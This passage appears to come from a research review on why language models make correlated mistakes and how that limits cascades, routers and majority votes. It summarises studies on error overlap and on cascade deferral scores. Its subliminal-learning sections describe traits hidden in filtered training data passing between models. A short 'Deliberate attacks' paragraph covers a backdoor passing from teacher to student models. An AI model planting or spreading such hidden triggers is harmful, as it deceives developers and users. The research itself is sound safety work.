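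Almost all models also favor some of the same wrong options. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still had strong preferences when he removed the question and left only the options. The chance rates in Kim's study and in CAPA assume that random errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so when two models choose a wrong option that most models favor, it counts as similarity between those two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by calculating how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, as a baseline for how strongly models in general favor particular wrong options.

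Flawed questions produce the same pattern. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of Bradley's 37 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptions. Automatic grading can also record errors that models didn't make. Chen had to regrade every answer after finding that an early version of the grading software had misjudged Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

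Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can raise φ by making some questions easy for every model that saw them. It explains shared wrong answers less well because, as Bradley points out, a model that had memorised a question should get it right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested the effect of contamination on forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Over 568 questions, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.771. Excluding questions whose outcomes might have leaked into training raised the average to 0.781, so leakage did not produce the overlap. The test included no two models from the same family, so it cannot show whether contamination widens the gap between families.

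### Results that do not show a family effect

Goel and colleagues' own results include a counterexample. They compared two Falcon models of the same size, one a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and the other built on an alternative called Mamba. Among the base models, the two Falcons were more alike than any pairing of a Falcon with Llama or Mistral. After instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the two Falcons were less alike (CAPA 0.11) than the Falcon transformer was with Llama (0.17) or Mistral (0.16). This is only one family, and its two models differ in architecture, but a buyer who relied on the Falcon name would have misjudged which pair was more alike.

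Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a similar result on mathematics problems. Madhyastha measured overlap as the number of questions both models missed divided by the number that at least one missed. The overlap was 61.8% for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, both from OpenAI, and also 61.8% for GPT-OSS 120B and xAI's Grok 4. It was slightly higher for Grok 4 and GLM 4.5 Air, which also come from different developers. On a test of following precise instructions, the overlap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 was 82.6%. These figures are only suggestive, because Madhyastha ran no significance tests and the measure depends heavily on the models' accuracy.

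*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked language models to guess the coefficients of statistical models before seeing any data. The errors of two Gemini models had a correlation of 0.986, and the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 had correlations of 0.957 and 0.970 with theirs. The higher correlation within the Gemini family is consistent with a family effect, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. The task also pushed models towards a common mistake, because a variable's simple association with an outcome can differ from its effect when the other variables are held fixed. On real datasets, the correlations fell once the analysis removed that discrepancy.

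The most direct challenge to the idea that models of the same family share more errors is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Models had to produce a number, so wrong answer options could not have influenced their errors. The errors were strongly correlated, at 0.83 on the main set of questions and 0.69 after a common trend linked to the size of the quantity was removed. But models of the same family were "not distinguishably more correlated than others". An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the answer key, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

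The same experiment also compared asking a second model with asking the first model again. The errors of two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for estimates from two different models, and the drop was similar on the other three datasets. For these small models, asking a different model added a good deal of new information, and whether that model came from the same family made no detectable difference.

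## Why related models make the same mistakes

Models in one family usually share several things at once, such as starting weights, training data, a teacher model, tuning methods and architecture. When their errors overlap more than those of unrelated models, the difference alone doesn't show which shared feature caused it. To separate these causes, researchers need pairs of models that differ in only one feature. Commercial developers rarely release such pairs, so most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models.

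Switching to a model from another family helps only with mistakes whose causes are confined to one family. Weights inherited from a common ancestor are normally confined in this way, as are a developer's private data and tuning recipes. Web text and synthetic data written by another developer's model are shared across families, so they increase the overlap in mistakes between unrelated models too.

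### Inherited weights

Kim and colleagues describe their regression partly as a large test of the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that models with the same components tend to produce the same outputs. Weights are the most direct component to share. A model fine-tuned for a new purpose starts from the original model's weights, so it should keep any of the original's mistakes that the new training doesn't change. Overlap in mistakes should therefore be highest between a model and its fine-tuned descendants, and fall as the descendants receive more training.

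Llama 3.2 90B Vision fits this prediction, since it and its text-only counterpart almost always give the same answer when both are wrong. Llama 3 70B Instruct fits it badly. Bradley found that model to be unlike its own base model, so further training can apparently replace much of what a model inherits.

Inherited weights may explain fewer of the mistakes shared by different-sized models in one release, such as Haiku and Opus. Models of different sizes have weights of different shapes, so the small one can't start as an exact copy of the large one. A developer can cut a large model down to make a small one, but if it trains each size from scratch, the models share data and methods, not weights. Even on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where related models often share starting weights, the regression by Kim and colleagues explains only 34% of the variation between pairs of models.

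### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning test more directly what shared weights do. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran the standard version of the experiment. They told a Qwen model to love cats and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except numbers and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. In one setting the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 87% of answers.

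A toy experiment from the original study suggests why the starting weights matter. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and has three extra outputs that the task doesn't use. A second network with the same starting weights is trained to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label. Because both networks start from the same weights, a change that brings the second network's extra outputs closer to the first's tends to bring its other outputs closer too. A network with different starting weights would need a different change to match the same extra outputs.

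The effect on language models is much weaker between families. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

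Qwen and Llama differ in many ways at once. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used two sets of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, to separately vary the random weights a model has before training, the order of its training data, and the text it learns from. They then tried to pass a teacher model's preference for an animal to a student through the teacher's numbers, and compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They had to retrain two Pythia models because the published versions had the same starting weights, though these were supposed to differ.

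In the table, a run counts as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gain is how many percentage points higher the student's probability was than its matched control's.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
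| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer survives every change. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes the opposite on theoretical grounds, that transfer requires teacher and student to share their starting weights. It also predicts that shuffling the numbers removes the signal, but in Pythia, numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies kept 40 to 92% of the effect.

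Strong transfer occurs mainly between copies of the same finished model. Two Pythia models that start with identical weights lose most of it when trained on the same text in different orders. In OLMo, sharing training text seems to increase transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights.

A student can instead learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which is a common way to train small models from large ones. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Unlike a list of numbers, however, these probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from them.

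#### How reliable the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the whole effect fragile. LoRA trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt.

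Feng and colleagues showed that the title is overstated. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when they used 500,000 examples instead of 10,000. They kept the system prompt the same in training and testing, so they didn't rule out the objection about prompts. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) report in *Subliminal Steering* that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models they tried, and failed for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

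Favourite animals are also very different from the mistakes that matter in escalation. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer, the transfer of a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in short texts, then trained a second copy on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. A Nemotron model from another developer stayed at about 10% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, although it reached 81% when trained directly on letter counting.

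A defect could plausibly pass from one model to a related one through training data in which no filter would find it, and pass more strongly to a copy of the same model than to an unrelated model. That should concern developers who train one model on another's output, but it doesn't explain why two models in the same family make the same mistakes when neither was trained on the other's output.

Researchers deliberately gave each teacher one strong habit or skill, whereas ordinary mistakes are numerous and often specific to one question. The experiments measured whether the student acquired that habit or skill, not whether its wrong answers on a normal test became more like the teacher's.

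### Teachers' wrong answers

Developers more often train a student on a teacher's answers to the kind of question the student will later answer, so the teacher's wrong answers enter the training data. If this is a major cause of shared mistakes, students should repeat their teacher's mistakes even when the two models belong to different families.

Goel and colleagues designed an experiment to study how strong models learn from weak ones, but it also allows a rough test here. They trained four small models on 15 tasks with two possible answers per question, then had these models label new questions. They trained larger Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on those labels and, for comparison, trained the same larger models on correct labels.

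On test questions that the small teacher got wrong and the comparison model got right, the student repeated the teacher's mistake 28% of the time. The student was wrong on about 3% of the questions that both the teacher and the comparison model got right. Some of that difference must come from difficulty, since the questions a teacher misses are probably harder. Training on a different half of the correct labels also changed about 10% of a model's answers.

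Sharing a family made almost no difference. The published figures average 27% for the three teacher-student pairs from the same family and 28% for the nine pairs from different families. The letter-counting skill transferred only within a family, but these mistakes also transferred between families, presumably because they were explicit in the labels.

A common teacher leads models in the same family to make the same mistakes only when developers use their own models as teachers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Qwen's weights and was trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, so it should share some mistakes with both. A buyer who escalates from it to R1 gets a model with different starting weights, but R1 is also the distilled model's teacher.

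### Web text and synthetic data

Different developers' models learn from much of the same public web. If a false claim is common there, many of them will probably learn it and give the same wrong answer, even if they are otherwise unrelated. This could explain the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found between unrelated models, but a general preference for certain wrong options would explain it equally well.

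They also cite research in which different networks represent text so similarly that one model's representations can be translated into another's. If models trained on similar text end up with similar internal representations, similar mistakes would be unsurprising. This is only a suggestion, and their data cannot test it.

A better test would compare the errors of models trained on the same text with those of models trained on different text, keeping everything else equal. The Pythia and OLMo models make a close version of this test possible, but Tang and colleagues used them only to study whether preferences pass from one model to another.

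Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another is trained on, can pass habits from one developer's models to a competitor's. In a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions in plain English, and researchers remove every answer that refers to the preference. Models from other families still pick up the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

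Feng and colleagues searched one such dataset for traces of the teacher's preference for Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new data and used a different model to filter it, the students named Catholicism about half as often. At least part of the preference seems to have passed to the students through the meaning of the text, which a student can learn without sharing any weights with the teacher.

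### Instruction tuning, rewards and architecture

Besides instruction-tuning a model, developers often reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. If companies use similar instructions and reward similar qualities, their tuned models should resemble each other more than their base models do.

In a preliminary causal analysis, Goel and colleagues found that their similarity measure, CAPA, rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They suggest that similar instruction data may be the reason. Their Falcon comparison shows the change more concretely.

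| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Every pair of models is more alike after tuning, even across families, and the increase is largest for transformers from different companies.

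Part of the increase may come from how CAPA is calculated. It uses the probabilities a model gives to the options, and tuning can make a model more confident. Suppose two models always choose the same one of two options and are right half the time. If each gives its chosen option a probability of 0.6, CAPA is 0.04. If that probability rises to 0.9, CAPA rises to 0.64, even though neither model's answers have changed. The published comparison does not separate this effect from a real convergence in mistakes.

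There is less evidence about rewards. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others which found that a single model's outputs vary too little, especially if the model was tuned on human feedback. Less variety within each model need not mean more overlap between models. It would if the rewards pushed different models towards the same narrow range of answers, but testing this would require varying the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

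Goel and colleagues infer from the two Falcons' similarity as base models that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Yet in the table, the Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral, which are also transformers, than Falcon Mamba was, both before and after tuning, as one would expect if architecture mattered. The two Falcons may also differ in their training, and five pairs are too few to settle the question. In any case, architecture is a poor explanation for a gap between commercial families if most of them use transformers.

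The last possible explanation is question difficulty, which affects all families. The same appendix groups questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity is roughly constant across these groups, rising slightly in the hardest one. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the rise in similarity with accuracy. However, because the check averages over models of all accuracy levels, it does not show directly that similarity still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions.

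### Deliberate attacks

Inherited weights give some reason to expect that a weakness found in one model will carry over to related models more than to unrelated ones. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears, and it partly passed to the student models. All the students were built from the same base model as the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how unrelated models would have fared. Average error overlap is also weak evidence about this, because it weights each input by how often it appears in a test, while an attacker chooses which inputs to send. If two models fail together on only one query in 10,000, ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker who finds that query can send it every time.

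## Which mistakes a cascade passes on and which it corrects

Because a cascade keeps answers with high deferral scores, the second model's lineage matters only for the queries that score low.

### The four outcomes

When the first model is right, the cascade usually returns a right answer, because it either keeps that answer or escalates to a second model that is also right. In the remaining cases, the cascade may keep a wrong answer because the score was high, escalate a wrong answer, which the second model may or may not correct, or escalate a right answer that the second model replaces with a wrong one.

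The table counts these outcomes for 10,000 queries, using the earlier invented error rates of 20% for the first model and 10% for the second. The deferral score escalates 70% of the first model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The two candidates for the second model are equally accurate and differ only in how strongly their errors correlate with the first model's.

| Outcome | Same family | Other family |
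|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 600 | 600 |
| Error corrected | 816 | 874 |
| Error repeated | 584 | 526 |
| Right answer spoiled | 17 | 25 |

An error counts as repeated even if the second model gives a different wrong answer. The cascade returns about 1,200 wrong answers with the related model and 1,150 with the unrelated one. In both cases, about half of these errors never reached the second model.

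Replacing the second model changes how many escalated errors the cascade corrects and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones. It doesn't affect the errors that the cascade never escalates, as long as the score comes from the first model and the threshold stays the same. A higher threshold would escalate more of those errors, but it would also require more calls to the second model and replace more right answers with wrong ones.

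Replacing the first model can reduce the errors a cascade keeps, but the most accurate model is not always the best one to put first. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that cascades starting with Llama 3.1 405B did best, even though the smaller Llama 3.3 70B did better on its own. The paper attributes this to the larger model being better at checking its own answers. Cascades were worthwhile only when mistakes cost little. When waiting time was ignored, a large Qwen3 model alone generally did better than a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents.

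### When escalation is worth its price

Deciding whether to escalate a query requires estimating the second model's chance of being right, even when the first model's chance is known exactly. Suppose the first model has a 30% chance of answering one query correctly and the second model has 35%. On another query, their chances are 60% and 90%. A cascade that escalates the lowest-confidence answers first will start with the 30% query, although escalating the other one would add six times as much expected accuracy.

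Bouchard derives the condition for the best threshold. Among queries with score *s*, let *m*₁(*s*) be the share that the first model gets right and *m*₂(*s*) the share that the second model would get right. Let *c* be the expected cost of calling the second model, assuming it doesn't depend on the score. At the best threshold *τ*,

*m*₂(*τ*) − *m*₁(*τ*) = *λc*

where *λ* is the accuracy that a little more spending would buy at the chosen budget. At the threshold, the expected gain in accuracy just justifies the price of the call.

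A confidence score leads to the right decisions if this expected gain shrinks steadily as confidence rises. This condition holds, for example, if the second model is equally likely to be right on every query, but it can fail if the queries hardest for the first model are also the hardest for the second. Bouchard credits Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) with working out when confidence is sufficient, and borrows their alternative of training a score to predict the second model's correctness minus the first's. Because such a score depends on the second model, changing that model's family could change which errors the cascade keeps.

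### How one score relates to two answers

Bouchard also derives an identity for how much a deferral score contributes. The identity compares escalating the lowest-scoring queries with escalating the same number at random. Random escalation also improves accuracy whenever the second model is more accurate, so only the gain beyond that comes from the score.

The identity uses AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let *a* and *b* be the two models' error rates, as before. Let *A*₁ be the deferral score's AUROC for the first model's answers, and *A*₂ the same score's AUROC for the second model's answers to the same queries. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the gain over random escalation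 is

*a*(1 − *a*)(*A*₁ − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(*A*₂ − ½)

The formula follows from ranking the queries by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Escalating a query changes the number of right answers by +1 if the second model corrects an error, −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The score-based cascade escalates a query of rank *r* for a fraction 1 − *r* of escalation rates, while the random cascade escalates it half the time on average. The query therefore adds its +1, −1 or 0, multiplied by ½ − *r*, to the score-based cascade's advantage over the random one. The average of these contributions is the covariance of rank with the first model's correctness minus its covariance with the second model's, and these are the two terms of the formula.

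This example uses the same error rates of 20% and 10%, and a score with an *A*₁ of 0.8. If the score depends only on whether the first model was right, *A*₂ is 0.71 for the related model and 0.68 for the unrelated one. The average gain over random escalation is then 2.9 percentage points with the related model and 3.1 with the unrelated one. If the score also reflects how hard the question is for models in general, enough to raise *A*₂ to 0.8, the gain falls to 2.1 points with either model, even though the score is just as good at spotting the first model's mistakes. In this example, the kind of score affects the gain several times as much as the second model's family does.

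A score that tracks difficulty shared by both models is lowest on the hardest queries. The cascade escalates these to the second model, which also gets many of them wrong. Easier queries that only the first model gets wrong score higher, so the cascade returns some of those wrong answers without escalating them.

### Bouchard's experiments

Bouchard tested cascades on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The pool had eight models from five developers:

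- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-oss-20B
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B
- DeepSeek-V3
- MiniMax-M2.7

Five of the nine deferral scores came directly from token probabilities. Two were regressions that predicted whether the current model's answer was right, and the last two predicted the benefit of escalating. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half the queries and measured accuracy on the other half, then repeated this over 50 random splits.

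Cascades of up to two models were more accurate than the best single model within the same budget, by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the benchmark and score. However, using a single model often leaves part of the budget unspent, so the cascades cost more. With one of the token-probability scores, the difference averaged 35 to 60% of the budget.

This probably explains much of the 8.2-point gain on SimpleQA. The score there was no better than chance at identifying queries the second model would correct, with an average AUROC of 0.49 across model pairs. But when the budget is too small to send every query to GPT-4o, a cascade can still send some of them, as could random escalation.

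Scores trained to predict the benefit of escalating did better on most benchmarks than scores trained to predict correctness. Two of the learned scores used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of the prompt and answer. Training the embedding score to predict benefit instead of correctness raised the gain from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, but made no difference on MMLU.

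Allowing more than two models in a cascade did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting was part of the reason, since longer cascades looked better on the queries used to choose them. Even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same queries, though, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

#### Artificial scores

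To test whether the confidence scores were limiting longer cascades, Bouchard built artificial confidence scores from the known right and wrong answers. Each had an AUROC of 0.9 for its own model, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores at the first stage. With the artificial scores, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks.

Bouchard then mixed shared difficulty into the scores, measured by how many of the other seven models missed the query, while keeping each score's AUROC for its own model at 0.9. The first figure in each table cell is for scores without shared difficulty, and the second is for scores with as much of it as the method allowed. The AUROC and the gain over random escalation are for the first model's score.

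| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer | Gain over random escalation (points) | Gain from allowing a third model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | +0.81 → −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | +1.07 → −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | +0.44 → −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | +0.57 → −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

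On MATH and SimpleQA, the score became clearly worse than random escalation. The most accurate single model answers only 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so many of the hardest ones are too hard for every model in the pool, and this score escalates those first.

Real scores fall between these extremes. On MMLU, one token-probability score had an AUROC of about 0.80 for the first model's answer and 0.68 for the second's, and it gained 2.3 points over random escalation.

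Models from several developers share the difficulty in this experiment, so using a second model from another family would not remove it. A better deferral score might solve part of the problem by separating queries that are hard for the first model from those that are hard for every model.

#### Which pairs the search chose

Bouchard does not analyse lineage, but an appendix lists, for each benchmark, the pair that was best at the largest number of budgets.

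| Benchmark | First model | Second model | Same developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | GPT-oss-20B | Yes |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | No |
| MATH | GPT-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | No |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o mini | GPT-oss-20B | Yes |

Only 4 of the 28 possible pairs share a developer, yet such a pair was best on two of the five benchmarks. In every row, the second model is also the most accurate single model on that benchmark. The search therefore seems to have selected pairs for accuracy and price, and any disadvantage of a shared developer was too small to outweigh them. Five pairs are too few to estimate that disadvantage, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-oss-20B may have little in common beyond their developer.

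### Two kinds of judge

Switching to another developer's model might be too small a change if all the models work in much the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a bigger change in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, comparing decision models with language models. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The language models in the study reason before they answer. The researchers expected this difference in design to produce different mistakes.

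The cascade's first stage was one of two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe or the Decider from Perplexity. The second stage was one of three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five models made the same 5,003 judgments. Each judgment applied one criterion to a text that people had already rated, such as an essay or a chatbot reply. The judgments came from nine test sets, seven that mostly used ratings on an ordered scale and two that used yes-or-no criteria.

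From each of the seven rating sets, the researchers took the 12 errors that Jev made with the most confidence. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched. The researchers based that figure on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. When the researchers tested the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated them, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors.

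A cascade keeps the first model's most confident errors. A higher threshold would send more of the 600 kept errors in the earlier table to a model that might correct them. But with Jev as the first model, it would have corrected at most 4% of the most confident errors, averaged over the three language models.

Some of the errors may reflect problems with the human ratings. On the six rating sets where several people rated each item, the raters disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters also followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the models read the researchers' own versions of the criteria. If those versions left out conventions from the instructions, every model would depart from the human ratings in the same way. The researchers consider this explanation possible but untested.

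#### What the cascades gained

The cascades reduced costs but did little to improve accuracy. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. On seven of the nine test sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared each cascade's accuracy with that of the best single judge, which could be a language model or the decision model. Cascades with the inexpensive language models gained at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the same data used to measure the gain. In the main runs, with thresholds chosen on separate data, cascades starting with Jev gained at most 1.5 points. They were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

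A cascade can be more accurate than its second model only by keeping correct answers from the first model that the second would have gotten wrong. For Jev, the best cascade kept few such answers, at most 14 on any rating set.

The Decider, in one or another of its question formats, was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so escalation could not help much. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, the Decider matched the human rating 47% of the time in one of these formats, while Gemini matched it 30% of the time. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the judgments that the Decider got wrong and 52.8% of those the Decider got right. Sending every judgment to Gemini would have corrected about 5% of them and changed about 22% from right to wrong.

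The study is a better test of differences in how models answer than of differences in lineage. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and some of its training labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as Luna. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. Jev's similarity to the language models could therefore come from shared training material, which a different output format would not remove.

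### Same-family and cross-family cascades compared

A direct test of the advice to escalate to a different model family would keep the first model and the deferral score fixed and compare two second models with the same accuracy and price, one related to the first model and one unrelated. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind.

The closest study is *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which built cascades of models that pick the summary people preferred out of ten candidates. Each model decides only if its confidence passes a threshold, set on human-labelled examples so that accepted decisions should agree with people at least 81% of the time. Otherwise the next model tries, and if the last one isn't confident enough, the cascade gives no answer. The main result is coverage, the share of cases the cascade decides.

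| Cascade | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Qwen 7B → Qwen 32B → Qwen 72B | 78% |
| Llama 8B → Qwen 32B → Qwen 72B | 79% |
| Llama 8B → Llama 70B → GPT-OSS-120B | 81% |
| Mistral 7B → DeepSeek 67B → GPT-OSS-120B | 77% |

The first two cascades differ only in their first model. If Qwen models were much worse at handling cases that another Qwen model had escalated, the all-Qwen cascade should have decided noticeably fewer cases. It decided one percentage point fewer, less than the variation of about two points between random splits of the data. The last two cascades both cross families and end with the same model, yet they differ by four points.

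This is weak evidence that family doesn't matter. Li and colleagues did not match the two opening models for accuracy or cost. The cascade can also abstain, so a mistake that the Qwen models share may show up as a missing answer instead of a wrong one. Coverage also doesn't measure how many of the first model's errors the later models would have corrected.

Error correlations allow an indirect comparison that also covers asking the first model again. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of models that vote on answers, reports average correlations of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. If every answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, the joint-error formula would give recovery rates of about 26% for asking the same model again, 38% for another model in the family and 42% for a model from a different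 family. On these figures, most of the gain over asking the same model again comes from switching to a different model, even one in the same family. The further advantage of changing families is uncertain, because in three of the five results behind the averages, the Qwen models' errors were less correlated than those of the mixed-family group.

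## Errors that every available model makes

Error correlations describe two models at a time, but many systems can choose among more than two. The accuracy of such a system is limited by the all-wrong rate β, the share of queries that every model in the pool gets wrong.

A router, a majority vote and a cascade all return an answer that one of the models gave, so they fail whenever every model is wrong. If every model is wrong on a fraction β of queries, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever the pool contains one, would reach that limit. Selection can therefore improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β. If the best model gets 10% of queries wrong, including 4% that every model gets wrong, selection can add at most 6 percentage points.

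With two models, β is the joint error rate *J*. Adding a third model can lower β but cannot raise it. If related models share more errors than unrelated ones, a pool from one family should have a higher β than an equally accurate pool from several families.

The limit doesn't apply to systems that write a new answer. A model that revises its code after a review may produce code that neither it nor the reviewer had proposed. In a Mixture-of-Agents system, a model called the aggregator reads several other models' answers to a query and writes its own. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that this worked much better than having the aggregator pick one of the answers. Retrying a model also gives it another chance to be right, so β describes one set of recorded answers, not everything the models could produce.

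### Why pairwise figures are not enough

For three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and each pair shares 12 errors, which gives every pair a φ of 0.5. Both pools in the table fit this description.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 64 | 72 |
| Exactly one wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
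| All three wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 88% | 96% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 88% | 72% |

These pools have identical pairwise figures, but β is three times as high in pool A. Chen uses a similar example to prove that pairwise figures don't determine β in general, and notes that the mathematics is classical. A buyer who wants to know β therefore has to count the queries that every model gets wrong.

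A low β doesn't guarantee that a vote will help either. Pool B has the higher limit, but its majority vote is 8 points less accurate than any one of its models, because two wrong models outvote the right one on 24 questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so β, the share that every model got wrong, was 1.6%. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often had the most votes.

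### Chen's count and its correction

In June 2026 Chen reported β for a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from expensive flagships to very cheap open models. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, a β of 5.2%. Chen also fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard way to build a joint distribution from pairwise correlations, to all the pairs in the pool, but the copula predicted a β of only 2.3%.

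Eighteen of the models also wrote programs for 63 hard competition problems, and all 18 failed on the same five (7.9%). On multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA test, no question was missed by all 52 models with complete results. But when Chen removed the answer options and had a panel of five language models grade the replies, all 18 models in that test failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Chen concluded that shared blind spots come from open-ended answers, not from the subject.

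A correction in September removed almost all of this evidence. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the project's web page, reports that an audit traced all 17 mathematics failures to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects and one was a truncated answer. Some reference answers were written in forms such as "864 inches²", which the grading software could not match to any model's response.

| Test | All-wrong questions, June | All-wrong questions, September |
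|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | None |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | None |
| GPQA without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
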